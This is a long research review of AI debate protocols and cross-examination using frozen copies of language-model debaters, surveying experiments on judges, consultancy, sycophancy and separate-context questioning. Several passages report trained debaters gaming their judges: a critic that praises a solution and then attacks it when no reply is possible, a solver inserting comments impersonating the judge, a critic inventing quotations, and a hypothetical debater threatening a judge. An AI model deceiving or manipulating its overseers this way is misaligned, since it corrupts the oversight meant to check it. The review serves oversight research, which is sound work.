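Failures in these trials are better evidence about AI systems than successes. If a person can win dishonestly under a set of rules, a more capable system probably can too. Filan asked Barnes how she would know that rules that held up with people were good enough for powerful AI systems, and she said the team could not strongly assure that. She hoped at least for arguments that particular rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies.

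The trials provide much less evidence about copying. Ben may disagree with Bob because they understand physics differently or because Bob's notes are incomplete. A copy can disagree with the debater only because of random sampling or a difference in context. The debater's hidden reasoning is the closest equivalent to Bob's notes. If the snapshot omits it, the copy lacks information the debater had, as Ben does when Bob's notes are incomplete.

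Using software closes some of the loopholes, because a copy answers the examiner directly and no one can gamble on a guess or inform a teammate. Other loopholes remain. An examiner could keep asking copies of an honest debater about something obscure until two of them disagreed, then show the judge the contradiction. A copy can also predict where a debate is heading, as Ben might. Flipping questions at random is easier with a program, because each version can go to a separate copy.

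Human trials also cannot settle whether two copies of a model would know what each other knows. One reader doubted that they would, because two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own. Someone replied that the debaters could share activations, the internal values a model computes as it reads, which in practice means consulting one model twice. The respondent was unsure about such details, but thought it mattered more whether anything like this would work at all.

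The judges in the trials were people, as they might be in real use, but the team assumed that they would follow instructions. Barnes told Filan that this assumption was a gap. A debater might stop arguing about the question and tell the judge that they will suffer horribly unless they choose its answer. Cross-examination does nothing to prevent this, because the threat is clear and the debater would repeat it consistently.

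## Debate experiments with language models, and the questioning they allowed

A program can return a language model debater to an earlier point in the debate, which OpenAI's team could not do with human debaters. But there seems to be no published experiment that did this so that someone could question the debater. Three searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found none, and neither did three wider web searches worded to bring up Alignment Forum and LessWrong posts and GitHub code. The searches did not include reading any code, so someone may have built such a debate without writing about it.

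Brown-Cohen and colleagues called cross-examination "quite natural" for debaters that are language models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes a version in which a debater may at any point erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The debate then resumes with the answer on record. This suits a claim that makes sense by itself, but questions about an ambiguous phrase work only if the model being questioned still remembers using it.

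Most of the methods and software needed for the test also exist. Kenton and colleagues sample several responses from the same earlier turns when they train their debaters. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this on a larger scale in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), generating 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, or about 52,500 model calls per question. The 50 critics of a solution all start from the same context and cannot see each other's work, as the proofs require of questioned copies. But each critic writes the next turn of the debate and is not asked what an earlier turn meant. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) includes a Python library for defining new kinds of debate and running them with any choice of models. Technical difficulty is therefore unlikely to have held the test back.

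### Judges who question a live debater

In several studies the judge could ask questions. The debater that answered had the whole debate in its context, so it could choose whichever answer suited its case at that point.

Most of this questioning happened in consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single consultant argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. The consultant defends a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right half the time.

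Michael and colleagues recruited members of New York University's debate team, who had read a story that the judge had not. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in the consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The right to ask questions did not prevent this, probably because a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask about, whereas an opposing debater does. When GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters, debate no longer made judges more accurate.

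The rules in that study let the AI debaters revise their arguments, claims and sub-claims during the debate. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) adapts the same prompts and uses GPT-3.5 as the judge, which gives feedback and asks questions after both debaters have spoken, for up to five rounds. A live debater could therefore change its position while appearing to clarify it. The opponent could show that the meaning had changed by questioning a copy of the debater frozen before the judge's question, although these rules would allow the change.

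Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters on the same kind of story. As the debaters got better at winning, the judges got better at finding the right answer. In consultancy, the judges got worse at finding it as the consultants got better at winning. Julian Michael points out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this comparison is flawed because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

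Khan and colleagues also ran interactive debates, in which the judge could ask questions. Each debater followed written advice to plan its speech. From the second round on, the advice was to answer any questions from the judge "in a way that most supports your argument". The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), who argued over disputed factual claims, received the same advice.

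A frozen copy would make this advice harder to follow, because it would have to answer without seeing the opponent's later evidence.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judge's questions did not significantly change its accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports the same from preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. Carro and colleagues allowed questions only in consultancy. People who questioned a consultant were right 51.3% of the time before and 48.8% after, a drop that could be due to chance. People who read a debate without asking questions improved, but the debate also had a second debater, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the questions.

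This is only weak evidence against cross-examination, because the judge who asked the questions knew less than an opposing debater would have, and the debater who answered knew the whole debate. The results do suggest that a weak judge gains little just from reading more answers.

### Debates in which nobody asks questions

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested debate on reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. The judge could question the consultant but could only read a debate. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly.

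The researchers also tried letting the consultant, or one of the debaters, choose which answer to defend. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), debate then had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy, but judges did better with debate when the model they were overseeing was wrong, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of a model debated each other about the stories, and training favoured the speeches that a separate, calibrated judge model preferred. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4%, while consultancy training brought no significant gain. Both debaters wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier turns. For the second turn, the program gave each debater the rules again and its opponent's speech. Saving a snapshot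 in a setup like this would mean keeping a copy of that text.

Anthropic (2023) had found in earlier attempts that its models often failed to engage with each other's arguments. Requiring debaters to answer direct questions would help, probably whether the live debater or a frozen copy gave the answer.

By 2026, some researchers no longer assigned sides to debaters. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer solves a problem and a critic decides whether to agree. Both debaters can read the critic's reasons. They then write their replies at the same time, and neither may question the other. The judge decides whether the solution is correct.

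The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for some of the pairings. This score, from 0 to 1, averages how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that accepts everything scores poorly. On the logic puzzles, a judge that accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debater and judge | Critic, with replies | Critic, no replies | No critic, solution defended | No critic, solution only |
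|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

A critic helped in five of the eight pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The replies added almost nothing, which suggests that follow-up questions won't help much either, at least when the judge can see the whole problem and the critic's first objection already gives the judge something to check.

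The judges also relied heavily on the critic. With Qwen3.5-122B as debater and Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely rubber-stamping the critic, even though they had told it to check the solution itself. (The questions that the critic gets wrong are probably also the harder ones.)

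Questioning copies of a mistaken critic might help the proposer. If the critic says that a program fails on some inputs, the proposer could ask several copies for one of those inputs. Copies of a critic with a real counterexample should keep giving valid ones, while copies of a critic that is guessing will probably give inputs the program handles correctly. But a developer could check the claim more easily by running the program.

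Julian Michael objected that a debate is not adversarial if the critic is allowed to agree, and called this design a "scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that it is not adversarial. A critic that gains nothing by misleading the judge has less reason to be vague, so this design would be a poor test of cross-examination.

### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

A critic behaves differently once training rewards it only for defeating the solution. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained the open model Qwen3-30B to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. One of the judges was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the game, the proposer writes a solution, the critic responds, the proposer replies, and the critic has the last word. Each debater reasons privately for at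 most 768 tokens before its first turn.

Training improved the solutions. With the weaker judge, they became more accurate than under consultancy, though less accurate than when the reward came from the known answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer game, the critic also learned to write in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

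The published curves come from one training run, though other runs looked similar. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which let the critic speak last and reward it only when the judge rejects the solution.

Questioning a frozen copy would probably not have stopped this. If a program saved the critic's context just after it said that the solution appears correct, and the proposer asked the copy to list every step it considered wrong, the copy would presumably list none. But the judge could already see in the transcript that the critic had agreed, and it sided with the final attack anyway. The proposer also has no turn left after the critic's last speech, so the rules would need to add a round of questions there. Even then, a change of mind wouldn't prove bad faith, because an honest critic may notice an error on a second reading.

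The copy might reveal more if its context included the critic's private reasoning. If the critic had spotted a faulty step and decided to save the objection for later, some copies might name that step when asked. The proposer could then show the judge that the critic had withheld the objection. But if the objection is sound, the judge should still reject the solution.

A simpler remedy is to change the order of speeches. Wells and colleagues suggest having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. In a discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), Elasky proposed a rule that each argument must come in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new. The judge would then ignore a late attack on a step that the critic could have challenged earlier. He also pointed to a rule from Barnes and Christiano that lets a debater give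 up part of its reward to get another round.

### Bluffs, skipped steps and ambiguous wording

Kenton and colleagues used a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family as both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, the critic. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. None of the participants could ask questions.

The share of problems Alice solved peaked at 74.7% when she trained with Bob, 72.6% when she trained without him, and 77.3% when she trained on the known answers. Without Bob, she also learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. A frozen copy would not help against this, because the judge can already see the comments, and a judge that is fooled by them needs better instructions.

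Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, and the judge often found this convincing. Bob could also ask several copies of Alice, frozen just after she finished her solution, why the disputed step follows. The copies should give much the same reason if Alice had one, and would probably give reasons that don't fit together if she had guessed. This would be indirect evidence about the final answer, which is what the judge rules on in these experiments, because a solution with a gap can still end in the right number.

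Bob also complained about the wording of the problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. A copy of Alice could say how she had read the problem, but it would take someone like the question-definer in the human trials to say which reading was correct.

Bob's behaviour got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Exposing an invented quotation doesn't require a copy of Alice, because a program can search her solution for it. A copy is more useful for checking the claim about misreading, because a copy from before Bob's critique can explain how she understood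 the problem without knowing that anyone would dispute it.

Letting Alice reply to Bob made the weakened judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what she achieved with the stronger judge. With the stronger judge, a reply did not help in preliminary tests, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found. Being able to question the opponent may likewise matter most when the judge is weak. But Alice used her reply partly to accuse Bob in capital letters, so a weak judge might also reward an examiner for making a misleading exhibit sound damning.

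In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training, she sometimes wrote in her visible text that she was supposed to be wrong. Repeatedly questioning a copy that still had this instruction would probably have produced more such admissions. Later, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, so there was little for questioning to expose.

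Carro and colleagues worried about a different kind of vagueness. Both of their debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, which its developer has trained to be truthful, so the debater with the false claim might drift towards the truth and restate its opponent's position in different words. They therefore required each debater to argue consistently with a general view of the topic. For instance, one topic was whether supersonic airliners had ever existed. One debater claimed that the United States government had only supported exploratory research in the 1970s, and the other claimed that it had restricted an existing market. The first debater had to argue throughout as if the aircraft had never existed.

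This rule relies on the debaters following their instructions, and a frozen copy would offer a way to check that they do. After the first round, the opponent could ask a copy whether any airline had ever sold tickets for a supersonic flight. If the copy said yes, it would abandon the general view it was meant to defend, and if it said no, it would make a claim the opponent could refute. The live debater, having seen the opponent's evidence, might find a wording that avoided both problems.

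The topic rule also let Carro and colleagues test whether what judges learned in one debate carried over to a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be due to chance. A weighted vote among several human judges worked best of the other methods they tried, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of their ways of combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly.

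### When the game itself goes wrong

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game, with rewards that matched the theory as closely as possible. The models still learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, or settled into play that gave no useful information. Some of these failures would leave an examiner with little to ask about. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work at equilibrium do not reliably produce behaviour that training can reach. This is also a warning for cross-examination, because its rules come from a proof too, and Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

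Arcadia Alignment looked for such problems without training a model. It sampled many solutions and calculated what would happen if the proposer always submitted the one the judge scored highest out of ten or twenty. On coding problems, the proposer then won more often, but its solutions were less accurate. Adding a critic solved the problem. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on coding problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no clear difference compared with using an ordinary critic. The main results cover only 28 questions.

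To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critics worked out their objections in front of the judge. They raised and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge distrusted them. Questioning a frozen copy would make this worse, since its answers would add to the false starts. Allowing private reasoning would help, but it would mean deciding whether the copy should receive that reasoning.

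### Why researchers have left cross-examination out

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the most specific published reason for omitting questioning. It leaves out questions from the judge for simplicity, because preliminary tests had found no significant effect. Those questions were put to a live debater, so the result does not settle whether questioning a frozen copy would help.

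*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post by a former competitive debater, proposed borrowing the structure of American policy debate, where speakers question an opponent for three minutes after each main speech. In the discussion of the post, researchers gave broader reasons for caution. One reply was that training depends on copies of a model playing against each other, and that extra roles and rules would need a strong justification because they could make the two sides unequal. This would make the game harder to analyse and might weaken the benefits of this kind of training.

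Elasky replied that theorists want debate to explore arguments too large for anyone to write out in full, whereas human debaters present their whole case at the start. He thought human formats were more useful for showing how debate can fail. But the post proposed questioning a live opponent, and its author found Barnes's earlier work on debate only after writing it. Cross-examination with frozen copies is designed for the large arguments Elasky had in mind. It also need not make the sides unequal, because both debaters can have the same right to ask questions.

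Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind have a different reason to worry less about the critic's honesty. They use debate only to train Alice, and keep only her first answer when the system is in use. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that he may lie. On this view, cross-examining Bob matters only if his lies lead the judge to reward wrong solutions. They do regard his attempts to manipulate the judge as the main weakness of the work, and they suggest that different rules might help.

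Cost and scope also limit what the experiments allow. The number of model calls in Arcadia Alignment's method grows exponentially with the number of rounds, which makes longer debates too expensive. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how oversight holds up as the gap between the judge and the debaters grows, models its debates on DeepMind's 2024 design. It leaves more elaborate rules out of scope, including some meant to prevent debaters from colluding.

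The choice of problems probably matters as much as any of these reasons. Most of the 2026 experiments use mathematics, code or logic puzzles, because researchers need to know the right answer to measure whether debate works. There the judge can often check a number or program directly, and a debater has few chances to defend itself by changing what it meant by a phrase.

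## Experiments on answering questions in a separate context

Questioning a frozen copy is useful only if later dialogue changes a model's answers and the answers it would have given earlier are more revealing. Researchers have tested both ideas outside adversarial debate, mostly to reduce factual errors. None of these experiments rewarded a model for misleading a judge. The wrong answers were mostly mistakes or attempts to agree with a user, so a debater with a case to defend may behave differently.

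### Questioning a model that remembers its answers

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) adapted cross-examination from the courtroom. A model makes a factual claim, such as that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. An examiner, often the same model with different instructions, questions the first model and can follow up on its answers for as many as five turns. The examiner, rather than a separate judge, then decides whether the claim is correct.

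The questioned model has its claim and all its earlier answers in its context, so it can make each new answer consistent with them. A frozen copy would have the claim but not the earlier answers.

Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and the small open model LLaMA-7B on 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. With ChatGPT in both roles, a majority vote over three examinations caught 76% to 84% of the wrong claims, depending on the dataset. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 18% to 36%.

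They credit the follow-up questions with part of this success. On one dataset, GPT-3 had an F1 of 78.0 with follow-ups and 68.3 without. (F1 is a score out of 100 that falls if the examiner misses wrong claims or rejects correct ones.) But the 78.0 comes from a vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also ran only once, as its scores suggest, the vote explains nearly all the difference. An examiner in a debate may also gain more from questioning several copies than from asking one copy follow-up questions.

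Wrong claims usually went undetected when the model gave further wrong answers that supported them. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, it said that three edges meet at each vertex, which fits its correct statement that there are 12 edges, and the examiner accepted the claim. A better examiner could have caught the error, because vertices minus edges plus faces must equal 2 for a solid like this, and ChatGPT's figures give 4.

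An ambiguous phrase caused a different error. ChatGPT claimed that Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing", which is correct according to the dataset. The examiner rejected the claim because Findon had two co-writers. It never asked whether "written by" meant that he wrote the song alone, though Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination for this kind of question.

Cohen and colleagues also told the models to make up false answers. ChatGPT, voting over three examinations, rejected 87% to 99% of its own false answers. But these answers were often easy to catch (one placed Fontenay in Antarctica), and the model was not rewarded for defending them.

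### Hiding the first draft

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers them and then revises the draft. For example, if the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, a good question is where she was born, and the answer is Chicago.

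In one version, the model answers these questions with the draft still in its context. In another, it answers each question in a separate run, without the draft or the other questions in its context.

| Task | Measure | Draft only | Checked with the draft in view | Checked without the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | Precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | Precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
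| Questions with several answers | F1, from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Biographies | Facts supported by Wikipedia, out of 100 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct. Hiding the draft helped on every task, although on three of the four tasks, most of the improvement came from having any checking step. A third version, which hid the draft but answered all the questions in one run, scored 0.36 on the first task and 0.21 on the second, so keeping the questions apart had no clear benefit. That is less reassuring for debate, because a dishonest debater that sees two questions together has a reason to make its answers agree.

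About 17% of the items in Llama's first lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The separate context doesn't explain the whole gap, since saying where a named politician was born is easier than naming politicians born in a particular city.

Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. With the draft hidden, precision on the Wikipedia categories was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained. An examiner would therefore do better to ask "Which numbers does your range include?" than "Does your range include 5?", even if the question reveals nothing about the debate.

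A questioned copy has to see a statement to explain what it meant, so it may still repeat its own mistakes, the problem Dhuliawala and colleagues wanted to prevent. Newer models have the same weakness. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle generally continued to shape a model's reasoning even after the model had correctly judged the draft wrong. Accuracy partly recovered in Nvidia's Nemotron models, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B still did much worse than without a draft.

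Models also find errors less easily when the errors are their own. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model's sensitivity to its own wrong answers was 1.78 on a scale where 0 means guessing, compared with 2.57 for plausible wrong answers attributed to someone else. The two sets contained different errors, though, and a model presumably finds its own errors the most convincing. Ken Tsui made a fairer comparison by using identical errors, as described in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). On average, 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else appeared to have made them.

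Song then tested whether starting a new session solves this. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions:

| What the reviewer could see | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the finished text, in a new session | 28.6 |
| The whole session that produced the text | 27.1 |
| The text and the original request, in a new session | 23.8 |
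| The whole session and its own first review | 21.7 |

The new session was clearly better than a second review in the old one, but not clearly better than a single review there. The first version of Song's paper claimed an advantage over both. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the advantage came from the first of three runs, and that one run of the same-session review had records that could not be traced to the model's output. On average, every condition caught less than a third of the errors, so a strong model can still miss mistakes in a new session.

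This evidence suggests that a frozen copy will be better at explaining what its debater meant than at admitting that the debater was wrong.

### Hiding a suggested answer

Sometimes a model's context contains a reason to give a particular answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model related to Claude 1.3 and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. They compared having the model reason step by step, split the question into sub-questions and answer them in the same context, or split it and answer each sub-question in a separate context. For example, to decide whether one band formed before another, the model would split the question by asking when each band formed.

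They then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. In another test, they planted a mistake in the model's reasoning and counted how often its final answer changed.

| Way of reasoning | Accuracy | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Final answers changed by a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Sub-questions, same context | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
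| Sub-questions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

The comparison between the last two rows matters most for frozen copies. Both methods split the question, but answering the sub-questions in separate contexts cut the damage from the suggestion by about two thirds. The suggestion never appeared in the reasoning that the researchers checked, so a reader could not have told that it influenced the answer. A judge who reads a live debater's clarification has the same problem.

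Separation also lowered accuracy by about four points, and the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. A questioned copy would have less trouble understanding such questions because it keeps the debate up to the snapshot. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tried a different bias, in which the correct answer to every worked example was "A". This had little effect on any of the three methods, so a separate context helps only if the surrounding text was influencing the answer.

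### Pushback and opposing arguments

Language models tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy, and often change an answer when a user disagrees without giving a reason. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this tendency in *Challenging the Evaluator* with eight models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. They took an answer from one model and a conflicting answer, with reasoning, from another. In one condition, a user gave the conflicting answer in the next turn of the conversation. In the other, the model compared both answers side by side in a new prompt.

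On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% side by side. GPT-4.1 gave up correct answers 23.5% of the time in conversation and 13.4% side by side, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 80.3% and 43.4% of the time. GPT-4o mini, however, was easier to persuade side by side. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and ask it to compare the answers.

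A frozen copy is more isolated than either condition because it never sees the opposing argument. This protects it from bad arguments but also keeps it from learning from good ones. Models in the experiment were more likely to change their answers when the opposing reasoning was better, but they also changed them for poor reasons. The sentence "The answer should be" followed by an option, with no explanation, worked 84.5% of the time and overturned 75.7% of correct answers.

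Kim and Khashabi noticed that the models seldom apologised and instead discarded their original reasoning or distorted it to fit the user's answer. Cross-examination is meant to expose similar behaviour, although a dishonest debater would distort its reasoning to defend its position rather than abandon it.

Pushback can also help a model correct itself. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a test for whether it raises accuracy overall. Let *a* be the share of questions the model answers correctly at first, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects after pushback, and *k* the share of correct answers it abandons. The gain is (1 − *a*)*c* and the loss is *ak*, so accuracy rises only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

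In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the Qwen model abandoned 41.8% of its correct answers after pushback and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones, while the Llama model abandoned 43.1% and corrected 14.0%. By the formula, pushback would help the Qwen model only if fewer than 23% of its initial answers were correct, and the Llama model only if fewer than about 25% were. In *Room to Reconsider*, letting models reply at full length before committing to an answer raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 points and changed the share of correct answers they abandoned much less.

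In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three small models changed their answers more often when a user stated an opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. If debaters behave similarly, a copy frozen in the first round will differ most from the live debater late in the debate.

Other experiments replaced the user with models that argue for different answers. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models discuss whether an answer was correct. When three agents based on Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, incorrect arguments from the others persuaded the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), over 97% of agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer, but models differed widely in how well they resisted an incorrect majority. These agents were trying to agree, and an agent could face two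 opponents at once. A debater whose reward depends on winning has much less reason to give in to a single opponent.

### The same transcript with and without one line

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out that an answer can also change just because someone asks again. A researcher has to subtract these changes to find the effect of later dialogue. Huang and Zhang (2026) did this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* with eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They saved a transcript that held a question and an answer, then asked for the answer again with a line of pushback from the user. For comparison, they asked again with only that line deleted. They ran about 760,000 of these replays.

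The version with the line deleted works almost exactly like a frozen copy, and the version that keeps the line works like the live debater. The same method would measure how much a live debater's answers have changed since a snapshot.

In the main test, models judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than without that statement. When the user mildly challenged the answer without stating a view, the increase was 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Claude Opus 5 showed no increase in either case. A developer therefore could not assume that a debater that resists one kind of attack will resist another.

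The shift was much larger on stories where the model gave less consistent judgements. Huang and Zhang had first asked for each judgement 21 times. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 25.5 points more often across all the stories, but 91.7 points more often on the ten where at least four of its 21 judgements had differed from the majority. An ambiguous phrase in a debate is probably similar, since the debater could plausibly have meant either thing. If so, a frozen copy and the live debater will differ most on the questions for which Barnes and colleagues wanted cross-examination.

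Seeing a saved answer also made the model more consistent. When a transcript held only a verdict that the model rarely gave, the model switched away from it about half as often as it would have if each answer were an independent draw. When the transcript also gave reasons, the model switched a little less than 40% as often as it would have with independent draws. A copy that retains its debater's argument will therefore tend to answer more consistently than one that retains only the conclusion. This makes an honest debater less likely to contradict itself by accident, but it also makes a dishonest debater harder to catch.

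Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to test whether models changed their answers for good reasons. When given a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51.1 points more often than correct ones, mostly because it reworked the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and it gave up correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

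*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a correct answer although the user has given it no new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Using a frozen copy prevents both behaviours. If the copy's answer differs from the live debater's, the debater may have changed its story to win, or it may have realised from the opponent's objection that it had made a mistake.

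## Choosing which context the copy receives

A developer has to decide how many of a debate's entries the copy may read. If the context ends too early, the copy has never seen the disputed phrase, and if it ends too late, the copy can tell which answer is safe. Huang and Zhang always knew where to cut because they deleted one line from a transcript and asked for the answer again. No published experiment seems to have compared the options for a debate, so most of what follows is reasoning from the published rules and from examples.

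### The primes debate as a log

A program that runs the debate about primes up to 20 needs a separate log for each debater, because the two do not read the same text at the same time. The table shows the dishonest debater's log under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, which have both sides write their arguments simultaneously. Each snapshot contains its own entry and all entries above it.

| Entry | What the dishonest debater's context gains | Snapshot |
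|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rules, the question and the answer to defend (nine) | Start |
| 2 | Its own argument: five primes up to 10, four above 10 | |
| 3 | The honest debater's argument from the same round | |
| 4 | The objection that there are only four primes up to 10 | |
| 5 | The choice of that objection as the subject of round 2 | |
| 6 | Its own argument: three primes up to 5, two "between 5 and 10" | Statement |
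| 7 | The honest debater's argument from the same round | |
| 8 | The objection that only one prime lies between 5 and 10 | Objection |
| 9 | The choice of that objection as the subject of the last round | |

The examiner can follow up on a copy's answer by questioning a copy whose context includes that exchange. For example, the examiner might ask a copy from entry 6 what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy might answer that the range starts above 5. The follow-up then goes to a copy made from an answer snapshot, which holds entries 1 to 6 plus this question and answer. This snapshot branches off from the log, because the live debater goes on to entry 7 and may never see the exchange. The program therefore has to store snapshots as a tree and record which snapshot each one came from.

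| Snapshot | What the copy knows | Evasion it blocks | What an honest debater loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The question and its side | Changing a fact to suit the way the debate went | Its copy has not seen its wording or its reasons |
| Statement | Its own words, but not the attack on them | Changing what a phrase meant | It cannot use a correction it made later |
| Answer | Its words and one definition of them | Changing what the definition meant | Its copy may stand by a slip in the first answer |
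| Objection | Which claim the opponent disputes | Only changes made after the objection | Very little |

The objection snapshot is a poor choice for questions about "between" because by entry 8 the dishonest debater already knows which answer is safe. An honest debater loses little, since its copy has had the chance to notice a mistake.

The start snapshot has the opposite weakness. A copy from entry 1 can count the primes greater than 5 and at most 10, but it can't explain what the debater meant by a phrase written later. It might split the range at 12, or use "between" in another sense. An examiner could then present an honest difference in wording as a contradiction.

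Copies from the start of the debate are still useful for settling facts. Barnes and colleagues note that debaters can use cross-examination to make each other commit to claims before the main debate, which gives them a set of claims that both accept. They tell the judge to assume that anything both debaters accept is true. In the primes debate, an early copy might agree that there are three primes up to 5, and the debaters would not need to argue about it again.

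When an argument is short enough to write out in full, each debater can instead commit to it in writing at the start, as a reader of Barnes and Christiano's update suggested. The person who replied expected to run debates much this way in practice. The snapshot should then be taken just after the debater writes its case, so that the copy can explain the wording as well as the facts.

The statement snapshot is the natural default for questions about an ambiguous phrase. The answer snapshot also allows follow-up questions, but asking several fresh copies of the statement snapshot the same question is a better way to find contradictions, because a copy that can read its first answer will tend to agree with it.

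### What the published rules require

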